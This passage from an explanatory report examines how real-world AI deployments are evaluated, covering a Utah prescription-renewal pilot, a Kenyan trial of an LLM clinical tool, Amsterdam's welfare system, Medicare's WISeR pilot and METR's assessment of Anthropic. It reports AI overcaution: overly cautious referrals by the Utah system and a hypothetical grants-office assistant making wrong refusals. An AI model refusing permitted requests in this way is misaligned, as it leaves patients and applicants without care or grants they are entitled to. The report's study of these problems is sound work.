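The rise from 91% to 97% shows why the procedure for judging errors has to be fair in both directions. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second opinions could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also checked a sample of the approved renewals, they might have objected to some. Both physicians also judged the renewal by the information that the AI had gathered, so they would not have known about a new symptom if the AI had failed to ask about it.

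The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that the physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is useful because 100% agreement is not a realistic standard, but it doesn't show how serious the disagreements were. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk in the disputed cases "minor-to-moderate" at most.

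The AI declined to renew the other 28% of prescriptions and referred those patients to a clinician. Physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious, which amounts to about 9% of all requests. Too much caution can also harm patients if they run out of medicine while they wait. One of Doctronic's founders said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the tuned system would be a new version, so the reviewers should restart their count.

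The state and Doctronic also changed the plan for collecting data along the way. They agreed to start with the main safety measures and add health and economic outcomes later, so after three months the state had no robust evidence of benefit. Putting safety first is reasonable, and the state announced the change openly. But a change like this should come with a date and a reason, so that readers can be sure nobody postponed an outcome because it looked bad.

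Accounts differ on how many cases physicians will review in the next phase. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare reports that the second phase will check 10% of cases. If physicians review 1,000 cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, compared with 3% if they review only 100 and find none.

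In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the pilot only after it began, called for its immediate suspension. The state refused. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it found that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". A dispute about whether a system is safe enough is easier to resolve if both sides have agreed, before seeing any results, what kinds of errors, and how many, would end the pilot. Such a threshold can't settle who should judge the system, which the two sides also disagreed about.

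### A city that stopped

Amsterdam ended a pilot because of its results. Its Smart Check system assessed applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The city hoped to catch more incorrect applications while investigating fewer people without good reason, and it wanted the system to treat different groups fairly. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the pilot in 2025.

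In tests on past cases, an early version wrongly marked people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, even though nationality was not an input. The developers reweighted the cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. Based on these tests, the city could have declared the problem solved.

The city first tried Smart Check on new applications for about three months in 2023, alongside its caseworkers. In this pilot of roughly 1,600 applications, the bias returned in another direction, and Smart Check now wrongly marked applications from Dutch citizens and women for investigation more often. It also marked more applications overall than the caseworkers did, without being clearly better at finding incorrect ones. The city ended the project that November.

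Only some of the 1,600 applicants were marked, and dividing them by sex and nationality leaves small groups, so chance may explain part of the new bias. If Amsterdam had required proof of discrimination before stopping, it might have kept Smart Check. But the city had wanted the system to do better than its caseworkers, and the lack of a clear improvement was enough reason to stop.

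## What did a large trial of a medical language model show, and what could it not show?

In 2025, a trial in Kenya tested whether advice from a language model helps patients in ordinary clinics. It used many of the methods described so far, including random assignment, blinded follow-up and a safety monitoring board. Medical notes were better with the advice, but the trial found no clear effect on patients' health. It was too small to show whether the advice causes or prevents deaths.

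### Advice in the background

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients there. As an officer fills in the electronic record, the tool sends the text, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool then shows a green light if the model found no problem, yellow for advice, or red for a critical concern, and the officer can ignore any of these.

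A statistician randomly assigned 52 officers to have access to the tool and 51 to work without it. Randomising officers instead of patients limited contamination between the two groups. The team enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. According to the paper, the tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, so either the model changed after the trial began or the description is imprecise.

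Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Neither they nor the patients knew who had the tool. The primary outcome, treatment failure, included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or a death. Two members of a panel of six family doctors separately judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group or seeing the AI's advice. A third member settled any disagreement that remained.

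The safety monitoring board held an early review after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. The team had to report serious events to the board within 48 hours. The paper mentions no number of harms that would have triggered a pause.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and the global health nonprofit PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda Health computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the fifteen authors hold stock options in Penda Health.

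### More failures in the counts, fewer in the estimate

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because failures were rare, this means the adjusted failure rate was about 23% lower with AI. Neither the raw difference nor the adjusted one is statistically significant.

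The two can disagree because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the patients in the analysis saw an officer with AI and only 24 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the group with more patients there will have more failures whatever the AI does. The example below uses the real numbers of patients at two clinics, but the failure rates are invented:

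| Clinic | Patients without AI | Failures | Patients with AI | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 4% | 1,088 | 3% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 1% | 90 | 0.75% |
| Both together | 986 | 2.2% | 1,178 | 2.8% |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it seems to increase them in the combined figures because most of the AI group's patients come from the clinic with more failures.

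The adjusted estimate is right only if about 2.8% of the AI group's patients would have had a treatment failure without the AI, compared with 2.0% in the other group. This is plausible, and the adjusted estimate is the better one to rely on. But the statistical model also changes how much weight each officer's results get, so differences between clinics may not explain the whole shift in the estimate. The paper does not give the number of failures in each clinic. It reports that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

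Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The AI group had eight more failures than the comparison group, which readers would not have guessed from the article.

### Better notes, much the same treatment

The expert panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with AI (confidence interval 28% to 136%), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

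The care officers gave patients changed much less. Of the patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without. The trial also found no clear difference in the use of malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed real differences. In an unplanned analysis, antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient with AI, while running the model cost $0.04.

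One measure that did change was the share of assessed patients whom officers classified as at risk of diabetes, which was 50% with AI and 54% without. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI had recognised that some patients already had diabetes. But the paper reports almost the same number of diagnosed patients in each group (32 with AI and 33 without), so officers with AI may instead have overlooked some people at risk. Because the trial measured so many outcomes, the difference could also be due to chance.

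A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), suggests why better notes may not mean better care. Health workers at two clinics examined patients, wrote a care plan for each, and then revised it after reading a language model's advice. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The main ratings cover 491 patients.

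The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections gave mixed results. Someone who reads only the notes cannot know about a symptom that the health worker missed or left out.

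The health workers in Nigeria had different training from Kenya's clinical officers, so the results may not carry over. But the Kenyan panel also rated notes, and officers could copy the AI's suggestions into them. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect the AI's writing rather than better decisions.

### The earlier study in the same clinics

Penda Health finished another study of almost the same tool four days before the trial began. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded this study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated a sample of the notes.

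These physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with AI. The published figures imply that they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. In the later trial, only about 2% of treatments failed. Either the physicians rated strictly, or most of the errors they found did no harm that would show within two weeks. Physicians who rated the same notes agreed only modestly on which ones contained errors.

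Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda Health phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients seen with AI said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. The company had no answers for about 60% of visits. The trial did much better, losing touch with only about 1% of its patients.

The earlier study also showed a problem with outcomes that depend on patients coming back. Patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. If an AI tool leads officers to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics, disappointed patients may go to another clinic, which could look like treatment failure. For the same reason,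 a tool that encouraged unnecessary prescriptions could look successful.

The timing of the two studies creates another problem. In the earlier study, Penda Health gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians for eleven weeks, and those clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. If the trial assigned clinicians without regard to that study, about half of its comparison group may have just finished using the tool, which would contaminate the comparison.

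By comparison, the trial's known contamination was minor. A configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the AI, affecting 45 visits, or about 1% of that group's total. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same clinics and could have shared what they learned.

### Bad advice and missing advice

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 plainly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Officers often seem to have ignored good warnings, which could explain why the tool had so little effect.

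Reviewing alerts cannot reveal the problems that the AI missed. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits they rated where the AI's last verdict on the treatment was green. A green light could also make an officer less likely to look again, and reading red alerts would not reveal this effect.

Many of the trial's researchers had also reviewed an older version of the tool, which officers had to consult by pressing a button. That review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found potentially harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 records, or 7.8%. Officers adopted at least part of that advice in 67 cases, but follow-up found no patient harmed by it. In 118 cases, the AI's advice reduced a risk in the officer's original notes. The tool can therefore introduce some errors while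 preventing others, and only a comparison of patients' outcomes can show which effect matters more.

### Large enough for a large benefit

The researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The formula for comparing two rates gives

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,316 patients in each group.

Because the team randomised officers, it assumed a design effect of 1.5, which raises the number of patients needed in each group to 3,474. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients raises it to 3,860, or about 7,700 across both groups. The paper does not explain why the team aimed for 9,000, but the extra patients could only help.

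The assumption that the AI would halve failures was optimistic. Some patients return because their illness outlasts even the right treatment, so an advice tool would have to prevent nearly all the other failures to halve the total. If the AI cuts failures by a quarter, which is close to the adjusted estimate, a trial of this size would miss the effect about two times in three. Agweyu and colleagues' more convincing explanation is that they designed the trial to detect a larger effect. They also write that there were fewer failures than they had expected, but the comparison group's rate was 2.0%, exactly as planned.

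The same assumptions show what other questions would require. The table allows for no lost patients and gives each officer 90:

| True effect of the AI | Patients needed in total | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 6,900 | 77 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 32,000 | 360 |
| Treatment failure rises from 2% to 2.5% | 41,000 | 460 |
| Deaths and hospital admissions double, from 0.37% to 0.73% | 19,000 | 210 |
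| Deaths and hospital admissions rise by a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.46% | 231,000 | 2,600 |

Penda Health could not have reached most of these numbers by running the trial for longer. Under the trial's own assumptions, 50 officers in each group provide at most as much information as about 8,900 independent patients, however many patients they see. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 independent patients in each group, so the trial would have needed more officers.

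After the monitoring board's first meeting, PATH hired two independent academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, to calculate how many patients the trial would need to show a reduction in serious events. They found that detecting modest differences would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial who works at PATH, told Michigan Public that the figure was about 139,000. Enrolling that many at the trial's pace would take more than three years, so the researchers' decision not to extend it is understandable. But finding out whether the AI doubled serious events would have taken only about twice as many patients as the trial enrolled.

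### Was the tool safe?

During the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or were hospitalized. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94. Among 100,000 similar patients, about 365 would die or be hospitalized without the AI. With the AI, the number could be from about 110 to 700, so the trial did not rule out a near doubling of deaths and hospitalizations combined.

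Missing patients add to the uncertainty. The team lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group, some of whom may not have answered the phone because they were in hospital. If five of the missing patients in the AI group had been admitted and none in the comparison group, the count would have been 19 against 17.

The panel concluded that the AI had not caused any of the serious events. This is only weakly reassuring, because a missed diagnosis after the AI wrongly gave a green light looks like any other missed diagnosis.

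The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the AI assistance "was safe". In the discussion section, Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of observed differences as evidence of equal safety, and acknowledge that they had set no non-inferiority margin or other safety framework in advance. The discussion is right, but the abstract's version spread further. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reported to the press that the study had found "no evidence of harm", without adding that the study had little ability to detect serious harm.

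The results for treatment failure as a whole are more reassuring. The Kenyan team set no margin, but the upper end of the adjusted interval, 1.08, would have met the 20% margin used in the Swedish mammography trial. An interval based on the raw counts would reach about 1.4, which exceeds that margin. At most 31 of the 196 treatment failures were deaths or hospital admissions, so these most serious events could have increased even if the overall result was good.

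### A trial aimed at harm

According to PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the trial's main aim was to test whether the AI could reduce return visits and emergency care. A trial designed to detect harm would make deaths and hospital admissions a primary outcome and set in advance the size of increase it must rule out. If the AI makes no difference, ruling out a 50% increase would take about 51,000 patients and 570 officers, so several clinic networks would have to work together. They should randomize separately within each clinic to avoid the imbalance between Kawangware and Pipeline.

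A trial could be smaller if it concentrated on patients at higher risk. The Kenyan trial left out people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, and only about 7% of its patients were infants under one or adults over 55. If a high-risk group has serious events three times as often, about 17,000 patients would be enough to rule out a 50% increase in those events. The results might not apply to other patients.

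The team should also check hospital and death records, so that it still counts patients who don't answer the phone. Following patients for several months could reveal harm from missed diabetes or high blood pressure, which 14 days is too short to show. As in Nigeria, a second clinician could examine a random sample of patients from both groups.

The most efficient improvement may be to use Penda Health's existing ability to run the AI silently. In the earlier study, the AI recorded the advice it would have given clinicians in the comparison group without showing it to them. Blinded reviewers could check the AI's first piece of advice for each visit in both groups, including green lights, and identify the cases where it was wrong. Analysts could then compare outcomes between patients whose clinicians saw the wrong advice and patients whose clinicians did not. This would concentrate the search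 on visits where the AI is most likely to do harm. Reviewers would have to use the first piece of advice because later advice depends on how the clinician responded to it.

Silent advice also forces a choice between protecting patients and preserving the comparison. In the study by Korom and colleagues, a young adult with chest pain died after visiting a clinician in the comparison group. The AI had produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. If someone monitors these alerts and steps in when a patient is in danger, the comparison group no longer shows what happens without AI. Before the first patient arrives, the trial team and its monitoring board should decide which silent alerts would justify stepping in, and they should count every time someone does.

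## Who evaluates deployments, and how independent are they?

In the Kenyan trial, OpenAI supplied computing credits but had no role in the study, while two authors held stock options in the company that ran the clinics. A single label such as "independent" can't describe this arrangement, because independence has at least six parts, and readers can check each one separately.

Suppose the assistant in the grants office doubles wrong refusals, and its supplier offers the office a free evaluation. The supplier could keep the harm out of sight in several ways:

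- Who pays? An evaluator who hopes for the supplier's next contract has a reason to play down the refusals.
- Who chooses the question? The supplier can ask only how much time clerks save.
- Who controls access and data? The supplier can hand over the assistant's drafts but not the final decisions.
- Who may change the system during the study? The supplier can make the assistant more cautious about refusals until the study ends.
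- Who can publish? The supplier can hold back the report until the office has signed a longer contract.
- Who can stop the deployment? If nobody who reads the report can switch the assistant off, the refusals continue.

The answers depend on who does the evaluating. Contracts and laws vary, but these are typical:

| | Developer | Deploying organisation | Contracted academics | Specialist evaluator | Public body |
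|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developer | Deploying organisation | A company or a research grant | Donors or the developer | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the question | Developer | Deploying organisation | Academics, within agreed limits | Evaluator and developer together | Officials and lawmakers |
| Who controls the data | Developer | Deploying organisation, for its own cases | Usually the company | Developer | Companies, unless the law compels them to share |
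| Who can change the system | Developer | Usually the developer | The company | Developer | Developer |
| Who can publish | Developer | Deploying organisation, if its contract allows | Academics, after privacy and legal checks | Evaluator, after redactions | Public body, if its political superiors allow |
| Who can stop the deployment | Developer | Deploying organisation | The company | Developer | Public body, if it has the legal power |

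Deploying organisations are better placed to evaluate an AI system than many of them realise, because they hold the records of what happened and can switch the system off. But the managers who bought the system may not want to learn that buying it was a mistake.

### A hospital that checked for itself

Epic, which makes records software for many American hospitals, also supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had already installed the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). At the threshold they tested, the model flagged patients in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

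Epic reported much better results for its sepsis model than a study in Michigan found. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 76% to 83% of the time according to Epic, but 63% of the time in the Michigan study. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals should do before they use the model.

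The researchers could not see how the model worked, but they could check its scores against patients' records because their hospital already had both. This also meant that Epic could not choose the cases. Other hospitals with the model could have done the same check before relying on it.

In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), by another Michigan team, then found a further problem with the original version. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time based on scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time based on scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. It seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which makes it much less useful as a warning.

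Neither study measured whether the warnings help patients. Staff at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital, tested this in a randomised study of about 600 emergency patients (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022). When doctors and pharmacists could see the model's warnings, patients typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. So an inaccurate model can still be useful in some settings, and a hospital can find out whether its own model helps by randomising the alerts.

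### Independence by permission

Outside researchers have much less freedom when the company holds all the data. Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Some users who had agreed to take part stopped using their accounts for a while, and others saw a different feed. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

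Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, was the official observer of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership for three years and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he calls the work trustworthy but not a model for others, because it was "independence by permission".

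The academics' independence was well protected in funding and publication. Meta paid for the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study, but the academics took none of its money for themselves. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, by CSMaP, a New York University centre involved in the project, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings. The academic lead authors had the final say over the writing.

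They had less control over the questions. Some wanted to invent new versions of the feed and test whether these reduced polarisation, but Meta refused. The experiments could show what happened when someone switched to a simpler feed or left the platform, but not whether Meta could have built a less harmful feed.

The academics also never had the raw data on individual users, though they could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it. Former employees told Wagner that these researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Meta refused to provide data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that some data of this kind had been available all along. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

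The order of the papers also tended to make the first headlines favour Meta. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. They may have suggested this because the experiments were also the quickest to analyse, but a published schedule, agreed before anyone saw results, would have removed the doubt about their motive.

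The most serious dispute is about changes to the system during a trial. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues (2023) compared Facebook's ordinary feed, which an algorithm sorts, with one that showed the newest posts first. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ordinary feed around that time to limit misinformation about the election. The comparison group's feed had changed during the experiment, and Guess and colleagues had not reported it.

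Using another set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. The election was on 3 November, so the changes could have affected about the last 50 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes cut untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed by 24% on those days, then without them that feed would still have had less of it than the chronological feed, but by roughly 32% instead of 41%.

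This calculation is only a guide, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the drop. Nobody outside Meta can do the calculation properly, because the dates and effects of most of the changes are not public.

Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, thought the paper didn't need a correction but readers needed to know about the changes.

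Meta's reply does not solve the problem, because readers could not account for changes that the paper left out. The academics had pre-registered their experiment, but Meta had registered nothing. In a trial of an AI system, the developer should have to log and date every change to either group's version, and the final report should include the log.

### When the vendor earns more by refusing

In January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, began a six-year pilot called WISeR. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes how it works. When doctors in six states ask to give any of 15 treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, an AI system assesses whether Medicare should pay. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, assigned a different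 technology company to each state. The government hopes to reduce spending on treatments of little benefit, which an official commission estimated at up to $5.8 billion in 2022.

CMS pays each company a share of the spending its reviews avoid, adjusted for its performance on measures such as speed. The company can therefore earn money from a refusal but not from an approval, and it may earn as much from a wrong refusal that nobody contests as from a correct one. As a safeguard, CMS requires a human clinician to review every refusal by the AI, but that clinician works for the same company.

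Doctors report delays, technical faults and unexpected refusals. CMS says they should get an answer within 72 hours, but the Washington State Medical Association told Knowles that some patients had waited four weeks or more. An 83-year-old in Seattle had three requests for a back injection refused and was outraged to learn that an AI had made the decision. Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed it, but it is unclear from the published account whether one did.

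These reports are good evidence that the system can fail, but they don't establish how often it does. Knowles describes mixed results across the country, and some companies explain their refusals better than others. CMS could settle the dispute over delays by publishing the waiting time for every request.

CMS must also evaluate the pilot, and the law requires the evaluation to cover effects on spending and quality of care. The agency usually hires outside research firms to do this, but it designed the pilot, pays the evaluators and decides whether to expand the pilot. Its main advantage is its payment records for Medicare patients in all 50 states, so the evaluators don't have to rely on the companies' own figures.

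The design makes their task harder. CMS did not choose the states at random, and with only one company per state, nobody can fully separate a company's effect from other differences between states. Randomly choosing which medical practices took part within each state would have provided a fair comparison group.

Payment records also miss some of the most likely harm. If a patient gives up after a refusal and lives with the pain, the records show only that Medicare saved money. The evaluators should therefore interview a random sample of patients in the six states and elsewhere, including people who never appealed. Doctors with no stake in the savings should recheck a random sample of refusals and approvals without knowing what the company decided.

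### Inside Anthropic, with redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It was not a field trial, but it shows what an outside evaluator can learn from inside a developer, and how little of that may reach the public. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw internal data on models, computing and staff. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

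METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The wide range makes the supporting evidence especially important, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

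METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This protects readers, who at least know what they cannot check. Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four developers including Anthropic, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text.

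METR is fairly independent financially. It is funded by donations, and its *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no fee for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nobody can say whether the result would have been embarrassing, but Anthropic controlled whether METR could examine the question.

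In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published before the assessment, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

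METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could drop a check and remove evidence, and METR could only report this.

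A company could keep its secrets and still allow more checking. It could let a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company, see the redacted evidence and publish whether it agrees with the first. It could also commit to releasing the evidence after a year or two, when competitors would gain little from it.

### Why let insiders evaluate at all?

Insiders can see things that outsiders would not know to ask for. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It has therefore begun to give METR's staff access similar to that of employees, so that they can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Without such access, the evidence might not be seen by anyone outside the company.

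Wagner's account of the Meta project supports this argument. The academics learned a great deal about how Meta stores and organises its data, and they could not have run the experiments without its staff. The missing network data also shows why an evaluator benefits from working inside a company, where they can search its systems themselves and don't depend on asking precisely the right question.

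Insiders also notice failures faster. At UW Health, coders who worked with the records noticed within months that a new template had ruined the accuracy of diagnoses. An outside team might have needed that long to get permission to read the notes.

These are good reasons to give evaluators access and to have the organisation's own staff help, but not to let the organisation choose which outcomes to measure, leave out results or decide when to publish. The grants office could run a trial itself and still have an outside statistician hold the random assignment, have outside reviewers judge the refusals, and sign a contract that guarantees publication whatever the result.

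### A public testing centre under political pressure

A public body with no product to sell still has political superiors. The US government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department and was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two unnamed former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Earlier, in October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there.

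Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Nobody has shown that the White House changed any of the centre's findings. The centre has also had no permanent head since a director resigned after a few months, and that director's predecessor lasted only days. If the centre published its methods and results on a fixed schedule, outsiders could see when a report was missing.

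### Would accreditation help?

According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. An accreditation scheme would determine who is qualified to do them. It could bar evaluators from owning shares in the companies they assess, require a waiting period before they take jobs there, and withdraw approval from those whose work fails a later check.

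California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies partly on government bodies being able to check companies' claims, since companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system for this to work. The report's contributors also illustrate how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one writer has moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. The report discloses both moves, and neither proves bias, but a strict conflict-of-interest rule could exclude many of the people who understand these systems best.

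Accreditation alone may achieve little if companies still choose and pay their evaluators. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor by lot. The auditor was paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. A scheme for AI could copy the whole arrangement, with developers paying into a central fund and evaluators assigned by lot.

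However, pollution is much easier to measure than some AI risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring it and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. An accredited evaluator would still have to rely largely on judgement. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can examine it and develop better methods.

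This objection is weaker for ordinary deployments. Reviewers can agree on what counts as a wrongly refused grant or a missed cancer, and methods for comparing the rates of such errors have existed for decades. Accreditation could start with these deployments, because a second evaluator can repeat the work and check whether the first was right.

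## What do law and research ethics require of a real-world test?

According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, the European Union has had rules since 2 August 2026 for testing high-risk AI systems on real people before they go on sale. The rules protect the people in a test in several ways, but a company could follow all of them and still run a test that would miss serious harm.

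### What Article 60 asks for

*Article 60* of the EU AI Act sets the rules for real-world tests of AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment, welfare and policing. A 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, extended them to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, where other laws on testing still apply.

| Subject | Main rule for the company that runs the test |
|---|---|
| Plan | Describe the aims, method, place, population, duration and monitoring |
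| Approval | Get it from a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, this counts as approval unless national law rules it out |
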